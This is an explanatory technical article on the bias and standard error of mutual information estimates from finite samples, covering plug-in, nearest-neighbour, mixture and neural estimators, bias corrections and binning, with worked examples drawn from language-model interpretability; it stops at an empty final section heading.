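# Uncertainty in mutual information estimates from finite samples

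## What is mutual information, and why is a computed value only an estimate?

Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables by how much knowing the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948, in the work that founded information theory, and Robert Fano later named it. Neuroscientists, geneticists and computer scientists now use it widely. In machine learning, researchers use it to argue that some part of a neural network carries information about an input, a label or another part of the same network.

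The definition of mutual information uses the true probabilities, which are almost never known in practice. Researchers estimate it from a finite sample instead, and the estimate differs from the true value, sometimes by more than the true value itself. When the estimate is small, the size of that error determines whether it is evidence of any dependence.

### Definition and properties

For two discrete variables X and Y, write p(x, y) for the probability that X takes the value x and Y the value y, and p(x) and p(y) for the separate probabilities. The mutual information is a sum over all pairs of values:

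I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The product p(x) p(y) is the probability the pair would have if X and Y were independent. The ratio is above 1 for pairs that occur more often than independence predicts and below 1 for pairs that occur less often. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, weighted by each pair's probability. For continuous variables, densities replace the probabilities and a double integral replaces the sum. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits; 1 nat is about 1.443 bits.

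Mutual information can also be written in terms of entropy, Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a variable. The entropy of a discrete variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), so a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Mutual information is then I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), the amount by which the sum of the separate entropies exceeds the joint entropy. For discrete variables, it therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate entropies.

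Much of the appeal of mutual information is that it can detect dependence that correlation misses. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, point out that it is zero if and only if the variables are strictly independent, and that it is sensitive to dependence that does not show up in the covariance. For example, if X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and Y is the square of X, their correlation is zero even though X determines Y completely. Their mutual information is 0.637 nats, the whole entropy of Y.

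Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable. Stretching the x axis changes the joint density and the density of x by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. By contrast, taking the logarithm of both variables can change their correlation a great deal when the fluctuations are large, as Holmes and Nemenman (2019) note in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*. A transformation that merges distinct values can lower the mutual information but never raise it.

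For a few distributions the integral has an exact solution. The one that matters most here is the bivariate Gaussian, the two-variable bell curve with correlation ρ:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6 this gives 0.223 nats, or 0.32 bits. The value is far from linear in ρ. It is only 0.047 nats at ρ = 0.3 but 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. When X and Y are Gaussian vectors, their mutual information is the sum of this expression over their canonical correlations (the correlations between matched linear combinations of the two sets of variables). Because the formula gives the true value, nearly everyone who proposes a new estimator tests it on Gaussian data first.

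### Why interpretability researchers use it

The activations of a language model, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, have no natural scale, and nobody knows in advance what form their relation to anything else will take. Mutual information suits them because it ignores scale and detects every form of dependence. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give a further reason to use it. The usual alternative is a probe, an extra model that learns to predict some fact from the activations, and a good score may reflect what the probe has learned as much as what the activations contain. To study how far ahead a model plans, they instead compress blocks of activations into a limited set of discrete codes, count how often pairs of codes occur together, and compute mutual information from the counts. They compare values within one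 experiment and do not interpret the absolute numbers.

Other papers relate activations to labels or to words. *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information to choose the words that best explain each feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active components, called features. The paper uses mutual information because the older method, collecting the text that activates a feature most, tends to return repetitive phrases. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks the dependence between a model's activations and the correct answer as the model reasons, and finds sudden peaks at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". It computes the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence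 Criterion, which measures dependence from similarities between data points and is not mutual information, so its figures are not in nats or bits.

### An example with 400 prompts

Suppose a researcher runs 400 prompts through a language model and records whether a certain sparse autoencoder feature fires on each prompt and whether the prompt has a certain property, such as mentioning a date. The feature fires on 100 prompts, and 200 prompts have the property. If the two were independent, the share of prompts with each combination would be the product of the separate shares, so the feature would fire and the property would be present in 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the prompts.

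| Feature and property | Prompts | Observed share | Share if independent | ln of the ratio | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, present | 60 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.1823 | +0.0273 |
| Fires, absent | 40 | 0.100 | 0.125 | −0.2231 | −0.0223 |
| Silent, present | 140 | 0.350 | 0.375 | −0.0690 | −0.0241 |
| Silent, absent | 160 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.0645 | +0.0258 |

The four contributions add up to 0.0067 nats, or just under 0.01 bits. This is called the plug-in estimate because the researcher puts observed frequencies into the formula in place of the true probabilities. Î usually denotes an estimate, I the true mutual information, and N the sample size, which is 400 here.

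This dependence may or may not be real. The property is present in 60% of the prompts where the feature fires and in about 47% of the others, which seems like a meaningful difference. But 0.0067 nats is only about 1% of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the property, and a Gaussian pair with a correlation of only 0.115 would have the same mutual information. Exact independence with the same totals would have put 50, 50, 150 and 150 prompts in the cells, so each count is just ten prompts away from it. The contributions in the last column of the table are also each at least three times as large as the total in magnitude, and they nearly cancel, so modest changes in the counts can change the estimate substantially.

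### How the main estimators work

The calculation above is the simplest case of counting in bins. A feature that either fires or stays silent can be counted directly, but for continuous variables the researcher must first divide each axis into intervals and treat each interval as a value. Kraskov and colleagues identify two sources of error in this method: the binned distribution is a coarse version of the real one, and the logarithm of an observed frequency is not the logarithm of the probability. The running example has only the second error. Narrower bins reduce the first error but increase the second. If the bins are so narrow that each of 400 observations has its own interval on both axes, the estimate is ln 400, or about 6 nats, regardless of the data.

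Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins. The standard one is the estimator of Kraskov and colleagues, known as KSG from their initials. For each data point, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their separation in x and their separation in y. It then counts the points that lie closer than this in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y. The estimate is

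Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

where the angle brackets denote an average over all points and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. Roughly, then, the method averages ln[kN / (n_x n_y)]. Under independence, about n_x n_y / N points should be near a given point in both directions at once; if the k actually found there exceed that number, the estimate rises. The derivation assumes that the density is constant within each small neighbourhood. A small k keeps the neighbourhoods small but makes the estimate noisy, while a large k smooths the noise and can miss fine structure.

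A third approach fits a formula to the whole joint density and computes the mutual information of the fit. The crudest version assumes a single Gaussian and puts the sample correlation into −½ ln(1 − ρ²). In *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2022) use a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves with different centres and shapes. Their program adds components until the fit to held-out data stops improving noticeably, then evaluates the integral by drawing random points from the fitted density. The separate densities of X and Y follow directly from the joint mixture. Methods that fit all three densities separately can produce a joint density that contradicts the other two, which adds bias. With any fitted density, the estimate will be off if the real distribution has features that the assumed form, such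 as a few bell curves, cannot reproduce.

Neural estimators skip the densities and learn the ratio between them. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, start from the fact that mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones. For any function T that assigns a score to a pair (x, y), a theorem of Donsker and Varadhan gives a lower bound:

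I ≥ E_joint[T] − ln E_product[exp(T)]

The first average runs over true pairs and the second over mismatched pairs, which come from shuffling one variable. A network represents T and is trained to maximize the right-hand side, and the final value is the estimate. The guarantee applies to exact averages, so an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true value. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) adds that this estimator has high variance. InfoNCE, a popular alternative, has lower variance but cannot return more than the logarithm of the number of pairs in a training batch, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

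In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared nearest-neighbour estimators, neural estimators trained on true and mismatched pairs, and newer estimators built on generative models. They found that each family beat the others in some settings. In low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than those trained on true and mismatched pairs and needed far less computation. Bad estimates are also hard to tell from good ones. Abdelaleem and colleagues write that no accepted tests existed to detect when neural estimators fail, and they propose a set of checks.

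### Bias, standard error and the sampling distribution

Whichever method the researcher picks, Î depends on which 400 prompts are in the sample. If the researcher drew 400 new prompts from the same source of text and repeated the calculation, the counts would change even though the true I would not. A second sample might have 55, 47, 138 and 160 prompts in the four cells, giving an estimate of 0.0022 nats. A third might have 66, 37, 131 and 166, giving 0.0154 nats. Neither set of counts looks odd beside the original one, yet the two estimates differ by a factor of seven.

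The estimates from many thousands of such draws would form a distribution, called the sampling distribution. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. The bias is the difference between that mean and the true I. Either the bias or the variance can be small while the other is large, so the estimates may cluster tightly around a wrong value or scatter widely around the true one.

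Holmes and Nemenman tested the KSG estimator on Gaussian data with ρ = 0.6, for which the true value is 0.32 bits. A single sample of 1,000 points gave 0.2802 bits, but no one could tell from that figure alone how many of its four digits were accurate. They also drew 20 independent samples of 200 points each. The estimates had a mean of 0.32 bits and a standard deviation of 0.12 bits. There was little sign of bias, but a researcher with only one of those samples could easily have been wrong by a third. Piras and colleagues ran a larger test of their mixture method, with 500 samples at each of three sample sizes, and found an average bias well below the standard error at every size.

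The observed frequencies are unbiased, meaning that over many draws the average share of prompts in a cell equals the true probability of that cell. But mutual information is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, and Abdelaleem and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of p still gives a biased estimate of I. Errors in the shares cancel on average, but their effects on the mutual information do not. The plug-in estimate is usually biased upward, which matters a good deal when the estimate is only 0.0067 nats. For continuous variables, the problem has no general solution because no estimator is unbiased for every distribution, as Holmes and Nemenman explain.

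With synthetic data, a researcher can draw new samples repeatedly and measure the bias and standard error directly. Real prompts with hand-checked labels usually come as one set, so any claim about how far the estimate of 0.0067 might be from the true value must rest on theory or on reusing the same 400 prompts. The bootstrap reuses them by drawing new samples from the set with replacement.

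## Why do independent variables show mutual information in a finite sample?

Two independent variables almost always show some mutual information when researchers estimate it from counts. Most of the work on this error comes from neuroscience, where researchers estimate how much information a neuron's response provides about a stimulus, often from a few dozen trials.

The plug-in estimate is the mutual information of the distribution in which each cell's probability equals its observed share. Mutual information is never negative, so the estimate can't be either. It is zero only if the counts match independence exactly, which in the running example means 50, 50, 150 and 150. If the feature and the property are independent and the totals are again 100 and 200, the chance of getting exactly those counts is only about 9%, and every other table with those totals gives a positive estimate.

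The estimate does not depend on the direction of the departure. It would still be 0.0067 nats if the feature had fired on 40 prompts with the property and 60 without it. A correlation would be positive in one case and negative in the other, and would average out to about zero over many samples. Estimates of mutual information are never negative, so their errors do not cancel in this way. For the same reason, averaging over many features does not remove the error. In *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) give this warning about averages over similar neurons, and add that the error is often as large as the information itself.

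### The link to Pearson's chi-square

A Taylor expansion shows how large the false dependence should be. For each cell, let q be the share that independence predicts from the observed totals, and let d be the relative departure from it, so that the observed share is q(1 + d). For prompts where the feature fires and the property is present, q is 0.125 and d is 0.2. The plug-in estimate is then

Î = Σ q (1 + d) ln(1 + d)

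When d is small, (1 + d) ln(1 + d) is close to d + d²/2. The observed shares and the predicted shares both add up to 1, so the sum of q times d is zero and the first term disappears. This leaves

Î ≈ ½ Σ q d² = χ² / (2N)

Here χ² is the statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1900 to test whether counts fit a hypothesis. It is the sum, over all cells, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count. In the running example, each count is ten away from its expected value, so χ² is 100/50 + 100/50 + 100/150 + 100/150, or 5.33. Dividing by 800 gives 0.00667 nats, close to the exact estimate of 0.00670.

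Marinescu (2026) derives this result in *Mutual Information Second Order Expansion Is the Pearson's Chi-Square Statistic* and attributes the small gap to third-order and higher terms. Multiplying the plug-in estimate from a table of counts by 2N gives exactly G², the classical likelihood-ratio statistic that is the usual alternative to Pearson's.

Under independence, both statistics approach a chi-square distribution as N grows. This is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, and the number of squares is called its degrees of freedom. If X takes Kx values and Y takes Ky, the degrees of freedom are (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1), the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. A 2 by 2 table has one degree of freedom because, given the totals, the count of 60 determines the other three. Pearson originally used the number of cells minus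 one, which would be three here. Ronald Fisher corrected this two decades later, after years of controversy (Marinescu and Balcau, 2025, *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence*).

Marinescu and Balcau also explain why squares appear. Mutual information reaches its minimum at independence, so its slope with respect to the cell probabilities is zero there and only the second-order term remains. When the variables are clearly dependent, the slope is not zero, and estimates scatter on both sides of the true value.

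### How large the false dependence is

The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom. Dividing by 2N gives the average estimate for independent variables:

average false dependence ≈ (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N) nats

In the running example, this average is 1/800, or 0.00125 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.0018. The estimate of 0.0067 nats is more than five times the average, which suggests that the variables are dependent. The chi-square limit also provides a formal test of independence.

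The same formula can be derived from entropies without assuming independence. Random fluctuations make a sample look less even than its source, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. For a variable with K possible values, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N), as George Miller published in 1955. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) combines the shortfalls for the two individual entropies and the joint entropy. In the running example, the entropies of the feature and the property are each too low by 1/800, and the joint entropy, with four cells, is too low by 3/800. Mutual information is the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy, so its estimate is 1/800 too high. The bias is therefore about the same whether or not the variables are dependent, provided that every cell is possible and N is large.

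The bias can be negative if some cells are impossible. For example, if the feature fired exactly when the property was present, the estimate would equal the plug-in entropy of the property, which is too low on average. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, uses such cases to correct the common claim that the bias is upward for every distribution.

Because the bias grows with the number of cells, it can distort comparisons. Ince and colleagues give the example of describing a neuron's response by either the number of spikes or their exact timing. There are far more possible timings than counts, so the estimate for timing has more bias, and a researcher may conclude that timing matters when it does not. The same could easily happen with a language model. If the researcher in the running example sorted the feature's activation into 20 levels instead of two, the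 average false dependence would rise from 0.00125 to 0.024 nats, more than three times the estimate of 0.0067.

Comparisons are safer when every pair of variables has the same number of values and the same sample size, because the bias is then roughly equal for all pairs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, for example, compare estimates between discrete codes and divide each by the largest in the experiment. A shared upward bias would preserve the order of these estimates but bring their ratios closer to 1. Their paper also analyses the finite-sample error and a bias-corrected version of the estimate.

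### As many cells as observations

Now suppose the researcher has two independent continuous variables, divides each into 20 bins, and still has only 400 observations. The formula gives 19 × 19 / 800, or 0.45 nats, which is the mutual information of a Gaussian pair with a correlation of about 0.77.

The formula is also too low here. If all the cells are equally likely, the actual average is about 0.53 nats. The expansion assumed small departures, but with an expected count of one, an empty cell has d = −1 and a cell with three observations has d = 2. About 37% of the cells will be empty, and each contributes zero to the estimate, whereas the approximation d + d²/2 gives it a contribution of −½. The chi-square limit has a similar problem because it treats each count as roughly normal, and a count that is usually 0, 1 or 2 is far from normal.

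Adding more terms to the expansion helps only up to a point, because the series does not converge. Moddemeijer (1989) showed this in *On Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information of Continuous Distributions*. He also worked out the next term, which would raise the predicted false dependence in this example to about 0.53 nats. His exact calculations show that the error per cell is largest near a probability of 1/N, which is the probability of every cell in this example.

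The 0.53 figure comes from a formula that Paninski derived for equally likely cells. With one observation per cell, the plug-in joint entropy is 0.573 nats too low. The two separate entropies have 20 observations per bin and are each 0.024 nats too low, so the mutual information estimate is about 0.53 nats too high. Its standard deviation is about 0.03 nats, so nearly every sample would give an estimate between 0.45 and 0.6. A researcher who repeated the experiment would get a similar estimate each time and might well take the agreement as confirmation.

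### The Miller-Madow and Panzeri-Treves corrections

The obvious remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. The Miller-Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2N) to each plug-in entropy, where m is the number of cells with at least one observation. In the running example, all four cells are occupied, so the correction lowers the estimate from 0.0067 to about 0.0055 nats. Bâ points out that subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged, so the correction adds no noise.

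The corrected estimate can be negative, even though true mutual information never is. For a 2 by 2 table with independent variables, about 68% of corrected estimates will be negative, and replacing them with zero would put back about half of the bias that the correction removed.

With sparse data, it is hard to decide how many cells to count. In the 20 by 20 example, only about 253 of the 400 cells would be occupied. Counting only those, Miller-Madow would subtract about 0.27 nats, leaving 0.26 nats of false dependence. Counting all 400 would subtract 0.45 nats and leave about 0.07. But counting every cell is wrong when some combinations of values cannot occur, and real data often have many such combinations.

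Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, address this by counting the cells that could be occupied, whether or not they are. Let S be the number of stimuli, R the number of responses that can occur at all, and R_s the number that can occur with stimulus s. In nats, their correction is

bias ≈ [ Σ R_s − R − (S − 1) ] / (2N)

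where the sum runs over the stimuli. If every response can follow every stimulus, this reduces to (S − 1)(R − 1)/(2N), the formula above. Suppose instead that the feature in the running example can never fire without the property. Two responses are then possible when the property is present and one when it is absent, so the bracket is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and there is nothing to subtract.

R_s is unknown, so Panzeri and Treves estimate it for each stimulus by trial and error:

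1. Pick a candidate value for R_s, somewhere between the number of occupied cells and the total number of cells.
2. Estimate the probability of each of these cells from the counts with Bayes' rule, giving the empty cells a lower prior probability than the occupied ones.
3. Calculate how many cells should be occupied, on average, if these probabilities were right.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the one whose predicted number of occupied cells is closest to the observed number.

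The prior is crude, but it affects only the correction. In simulations with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins, this method needed about 16 trials per stimulus to reduce the bias to a few per cent of the true value, while the uncorrected estimate needed 256. A third method, which shuffles the responses and subtracts the mutual information that remains, needed about 100. Shuffling puts responses into cells that the real data could never occupy, so this method can subtract too much.

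Sixteen trials per stimulus with 16 bins is one observation per cell, as in the 20 by 20 example, where even a perfect count of the cells left an error of 0.07 nats. The simulated neurons were probably an easier case, because many of their responses were practically impossible for a given stimulus, so the data fell into fewer cells. Data that spread over all the cells need much larger samples. In a simulation with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the uncorrected bias became negligible only at 8,192 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response.

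### When the number of bins grows with the data

Researchers with more data tend to use finer bins, which can cancel the benefit of the larger sample. Paninski proved that if the number of cells grows in proportion to N, the usual entropy estimates converge to a wrong value, because their bias remains even as their variance shrinks to zero. This holds for the plug-in estimate, the Miller-Madow correction and the jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one observation at a time.

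Suppose all cells are equally likely and there is one observation per cell on average. About 37% of the cells will be empty, 37% will have one observation, 18% two, 6% three and 2% four or more. These proportions are the same with 400 cells as with four million. Entropy depends only on the cells' shares of the observations, not on which cell has which share, so the plug-in estimate converges to the entropy of these uneven shares, even though the true distribution is even.

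For example, suppose the researcher collects 1,600 observations instead of 400 and uses 40 bins per variable instead of 20. The average false dependence rises slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55 nats, and is still 0.26 nats after the Miller-Madow correction. If the cells far outnumber the observations, the corrections recover a smaller share of the missing joint entropy. Miller-Madow adds back only half a nat and the jackknife one nat, while the shortfall grows as the logarithm of the number of cells per observation. At 100 cells per observation, it is about 4.6 nats. Binning several continuous variables at once quickly leads to ratios like this.

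Paninski also proved that all three estimates converge to the true mutual information if the number of cells grows more slowly than N and the bins still become fine enough to capture the whole relationship. He designed another estimator that minimizes a bound on the worst possible error. In a test with 50 observations and 200 cells, its largest error was about half that of the jackknife and a fifth that of the plug-in estimate. But if N grows only as the number of cells raised to some power below one, such as its square root, no estimator converges to the true value for every distribution. Paninski therefore asks researchers to report both the sample size and the number of cells, because readers cannot judge an estimate without them.

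Sometimes a neural network determines the cells. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) studies a common type of network that divides its inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. The paper estimates how much information an input's region gives about its label. In larger networks almost every input has a region to itself, so the region identifies the input and therefore its label. The estimate then equals the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything.

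In the paper's tests, four standard corrections did not repair such estimates. With ten equally common labels, for example, the estimate is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Counting every combination of region and label as possible would subtract about 4.5 nats, leaving an impossible value of about −2.2, while counting only the occupied combinations would subtract almost nothing. The paper instead recommends reporting the number of occupied regions divided by N, along with the share of regions that contain a single input. As the first figure approaches 1, the estimate becomes meaningless.

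### Why coarse bins usually hide dependence

Coarse bins cause a different error, usually in the opposite direction. Binning merges values, so it can only lower the true mutual information, and this loss does not shrink as N grows.

Moddemeijer calculated both errors for Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, using K bins of equal width on each axis. If w is the width of a bin in standard deviations, then

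average Î ≈ I + (K − 1)² / (2N) − ρ² w² / [ 12 (1 − ρ²) ]

When ρ = 0.6, the true mutual information is 0.223 nats. With N = 400 and six bins per axis covering three standard deviations on either side of the mean, the finite sample adds 0.031 nats and the coarse bins remove 0.047, so the estimate is slightly too low on average. With eight bins per axis over the same range, the sample adds 0.061 nats and the bins remove 0.026, so the estimate is too high on average. These figures are rough because the corner cells of the grid would almost never fill, which means the amount added by the finite sample is somewhat overstated.

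The two errors cancel between six and seven bins here, but the best number depends on ρ, which the researcher wants to find out. For independent variables the best number is one, because a single bin always gives an estimate of zero. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many response bins as there are trials per stimulus and then correcting for the bias. This keeps the loss from coarse bins small but leaves about one observation per cell, where the corrections are least reliable.

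All of this assumes that the researcher chose the bins without looking at the data. Someone who tries several sets of bins and keeps the one with the highest estimate also selects for chance departures from independence, so even coarse bins can exaggerate the dependence.

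## How does the error shrink as the sample grows?

A larger sample reduces both the bias and the standard error of an estimate, but usually at different rates. If the number of cells stays fixed, the bias of the plug-in estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N. When the variables are dependent, the standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, so with enough data it exceeds the bias.

### The standard error under dependence

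Let L be the log ratio of a single observation, ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], calculated from the true probabilities. Mutual information is the average of L. A researcher who knew these probabilities could estimate mutual information without bias by averaging L over the N prompts. The variance of this estimate would be Var(L)/N, as for the mean of any N independent measurements.

In practice the researcher has only the observed frequencies. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou (2015), in *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality*, split the plug-in estimate in a way that shows how little difference this makes. They study sequences in which each value depends on earlier ones, but the same algebra works for independent pairs:

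Î = (mean of L over the sample) + D(joint) − D(X) − D(Y)

Each D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from the true probabilities, for the cells of the table, for X alone and for Y alone. This divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the two distributions. Observed frequencies typically miss the true probabilities by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so each D is proportional to 1/N. The mean of L misses I by an amount proportional to 1/√N, which for large N is nearly the whole error. Therefore

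standard error of Î ≈ √( Var(L) / N )

and the estimates are approximately normally distributed around I. The D terms supply the bias, which for a 2 by 2 table averages 1/(2N).

In the running example, the researcher can also estimate Var(L) from the observed shares. The squares of the four log ratios, weighted by the shares, add up to 0.0133. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of about 0.01325, so L has a standard deviation of 0.115 nats, about 17 times its mean. Dividing the standard deviation by √400, or 20, gives a standard error of 0.0058 nats for an estimate of 0.0067. With 4,000 prompts in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 0.0067, but the standard error would be 0.0018.

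The formula needs an estimate of Var(L), and bounds that don't need one are too loose to be useful. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the tightest known bound for all discrete distributions as roughly ln N / √N. At N = 400 this is 0.30 nats, about 50 times the standard error above. In the paper's simulations with 100 distributions, the spread was also far below the bound.

*On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (Huffmann and Mittelbach, 2021) shows that, for Gaussian variables, Var(L) equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations. For two single variables this is ρ², so the standard error is about |ρ|/√N nats. The standard error can never exceed 1/√N, while the mutual information grows without limit, so the relative error is much smaller when the dependence is strong. With N = 400, the standard error is about 5% of the true value when ρ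 = 0.9 and 32% when ρ = 0.3.

### What changes at independence

If the variables are independent, the ratio of probabilities is 1 for every pair, so L is always zero. The mean of L then contributes no error, and the estimate consists entirely of the D terms. It follows a scaled chi-square distribution whose spread shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For a 2 by 2 table, the standard error is about 0.71/N.

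| N | Bias, with or without dependence (nats) | Standard error if I = 0.0067 | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00125 | 0.0058 | 0.0018 |
| 4,000 | 0.000125 | 0.0018 | 0.00018 |
| 40,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.00058 | 0.000018 |

When the variables are dependent, the bias falls from about a fifth of the standard error at N = 400 to about 2% of it at N = 40,000. When they are independent, the bias and standard error shrink at the same rate, so the standard error stays about 1.4 times the bias however large the sample.

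The bias column also holds for a Gaussian pair when the researcher puts the sample correlation into the formula. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (Rice, 2026) proves that the bias of the Gaussian plug-in estimate depends only on the sample size N and the number of variables, not on how strongly they are related. For p variables on one side and r on the other, the bias is close to pr/(2N) when p and r are small compared with N.

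There is no sharp boundary between the two regimes. When dependence is weak, the variance of the plug-in estimate is approximately

2I/N + (degrees of freedom) / (2N²)

The two parts are equal when I equals the degrees of freedom divided by 4N, which is about 0.0006 nats for a 2 by 2 table of 400 prompts. In the running example, I is well above this, so the extra part raises the standard error only from 0.0058 to 0.0060.

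Even so, the normal approximation is poor there. The usual 95% interval, the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, would run from −0.005 to 0.018 nats, although mutual information cannot be negative. For Gaussian data, *Operator uncertainty and cross-domain information in quantum signals* (2026) recommends calculating an interval for the correlation and converting its endpoints into mutual information. If the correlation interval includes zero, the lower endpoint for mutual information is zero. For a Gaussian pair with a sample correlation of 0.115 and N = 400, the correlation interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.21, which converts to about 0.0002 to 0.023 nats. The upper endpoint is more than three times the estimate.

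Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou also point out an exception, which is that Var(L) can be zero even when the variables are dependent. Suppose half the prompts have the property and the feature fires on exactly those prompts. The ratio is then 2 for every prompt that can occur, so L is always ln 2 and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The ratio is rarely this close to constant in real data.

### The relative error of a weak dependence

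A standard error of 0.0058 nats would be negligible for an estimate of 0.5 but is serious for one of 0.0067. For weak dependence, a simple rule gives the relative error. Write d again for a cell's relative departure from independence, this time in the true probabilities. When d is small, L = ln(1 + d) is close to d, so Var(L) is close to the average of d². The mutual information is close to half that average, as in the link to Pearson's chi-square. Hence Var(L) ≈ 2I, and

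standard error / I ≈ √( 2 / (N·I) )

In the running example, this gives 86%, in agreement with the full calculation. To reach a relative error of 10%, the researcher needs about 200/I observations:

| True mutual information (nats) | Equivalent Gaussian correlation | Independent observations for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 200,000 |

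The running example would need about 30,000 prompts. The required sample sizes are so large because halving every departure d divides the mutual information by four but only halves the standard error. Detecting a dependence takes far fewer observations than measuring it this precisely.

The rule covers only the standard error, so the bias must be checked separately. With 200,000 observations, the bias for a 2 by 2 table is 0.0000025 nats, which is negligible. For a 20 by 20 table it is 0.0009 nats, nearly as large as the 0.001 nats the researcher wants to measure.

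A simulation by Bâ shows both bias and random error. Bâ used a table of three age classes of drivers against four levels of insurance claim, with a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats, and drew 500 samples at each of seven sizes from 10 to 1,000. The standard deviation of the estimates fell at the expected 1/√N rate. The bias formula gives 3/N for this table, so at N = 100 the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.03 nats, which is three times the true value. Bâ considers the correction optional from N = 500 onwards, but that advice is hard to accept for mutual information this small, because the bias at N = 500 is still 0.006 nats, more than 60% of the true value. Subtracting the bias leaves the standard error, which at N = 1,000 is about 0.0045 nats, nearly half the true value.

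### Simulations with continuous variables

The derivation above applies to plug-in estimates. For nearest-neighbour and mixture methods, the evidence comes mainly from simulation.

Holmes and Nemenman generated 100 Gaussian data sets at each of several sample sizes, with correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and applied the KSG estimator with k = 1. Above about 50 points, the variance of the estimates was proportional to 1/N for all three correlations, where N is the sample size. They had expected this because the KSG estimate is an average of N contributions, one from each data point. The variance also scaled as 1/N for log-normal data after they used ranks to convert each variable to a standard normal one.

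The error shrinks at the rate the theory predicts, but its size can differ from the prediction. At ρ = 0.6 and N = 200, the Gaussian formula gives a standard error of 0.042 nats, or 0.061 bits. The 20 KSG estimates described earlier, from samples of the same size, had a standard deviation about twice as large. This ratio is rough because it comes from only 20 estimates, but it suggests that KSG with k = 1 needs about four times as many observations to be as precise as a method that correctly assumes Gaussian data.

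The error shrinks at the same rate with the mixture method of Piras and colleagues. In their test, with ρ = 0.6 and N = 200, 2,000 and 20,000, the standard deviation shrank in proportion to 1/√N and the average bias approached zero. Both results held when they applied a cubic or a logarithmic function to one of the variables. The test of the rate is slightly indirect, because they plotted the standard deviations that their program reported for each sample, not the scatter of the 500 estimates at each size.

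Non-normal data can cause more trouble than these results suggest. Grigorenko and Grigorenko (2024), in *Estimation and Confidence Intervals for Mutual Information*, ran the KSG estimator with k = 4 on samples of 100 to one million points, 1,000 times per size. They conclude that intervals are generally wider and converge more slowly for non-normal data, but their detailed results are more mixed. For both normal and log-normal data, the range containing the middle 90% of estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√N, with no significant bias. Data from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution behaved similarly.

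The serious failures came when both variables were cubed. Cubing leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but the estimates were still clearly biased at N = 100,000. The intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so a researcher could not have detected the bias from the intervals alone. Even with two million points, the bias was about 4% for cubed log-normal data and worse for cubed Student t data. Cubing stretches the tails and, for normal data, crowds points together near zero. The density can then change sharply within a small neighbourhood, whereas KSG assumes it is constant there.

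The rank conversion that Holmes and Nemenman recommend would avoid this failure, because cubing does not change the order of the values and the converted data would be identical. It may not be enough for other distributions. The two papers also disagree about unconverted log-normal data. Holmes and Nemenman found a severe downward bias at N = 10,000, whereas Grigorenko and Grigorenko found no significant bias. Neither paper explains the difference.

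### Correlated observations and the effective sample size

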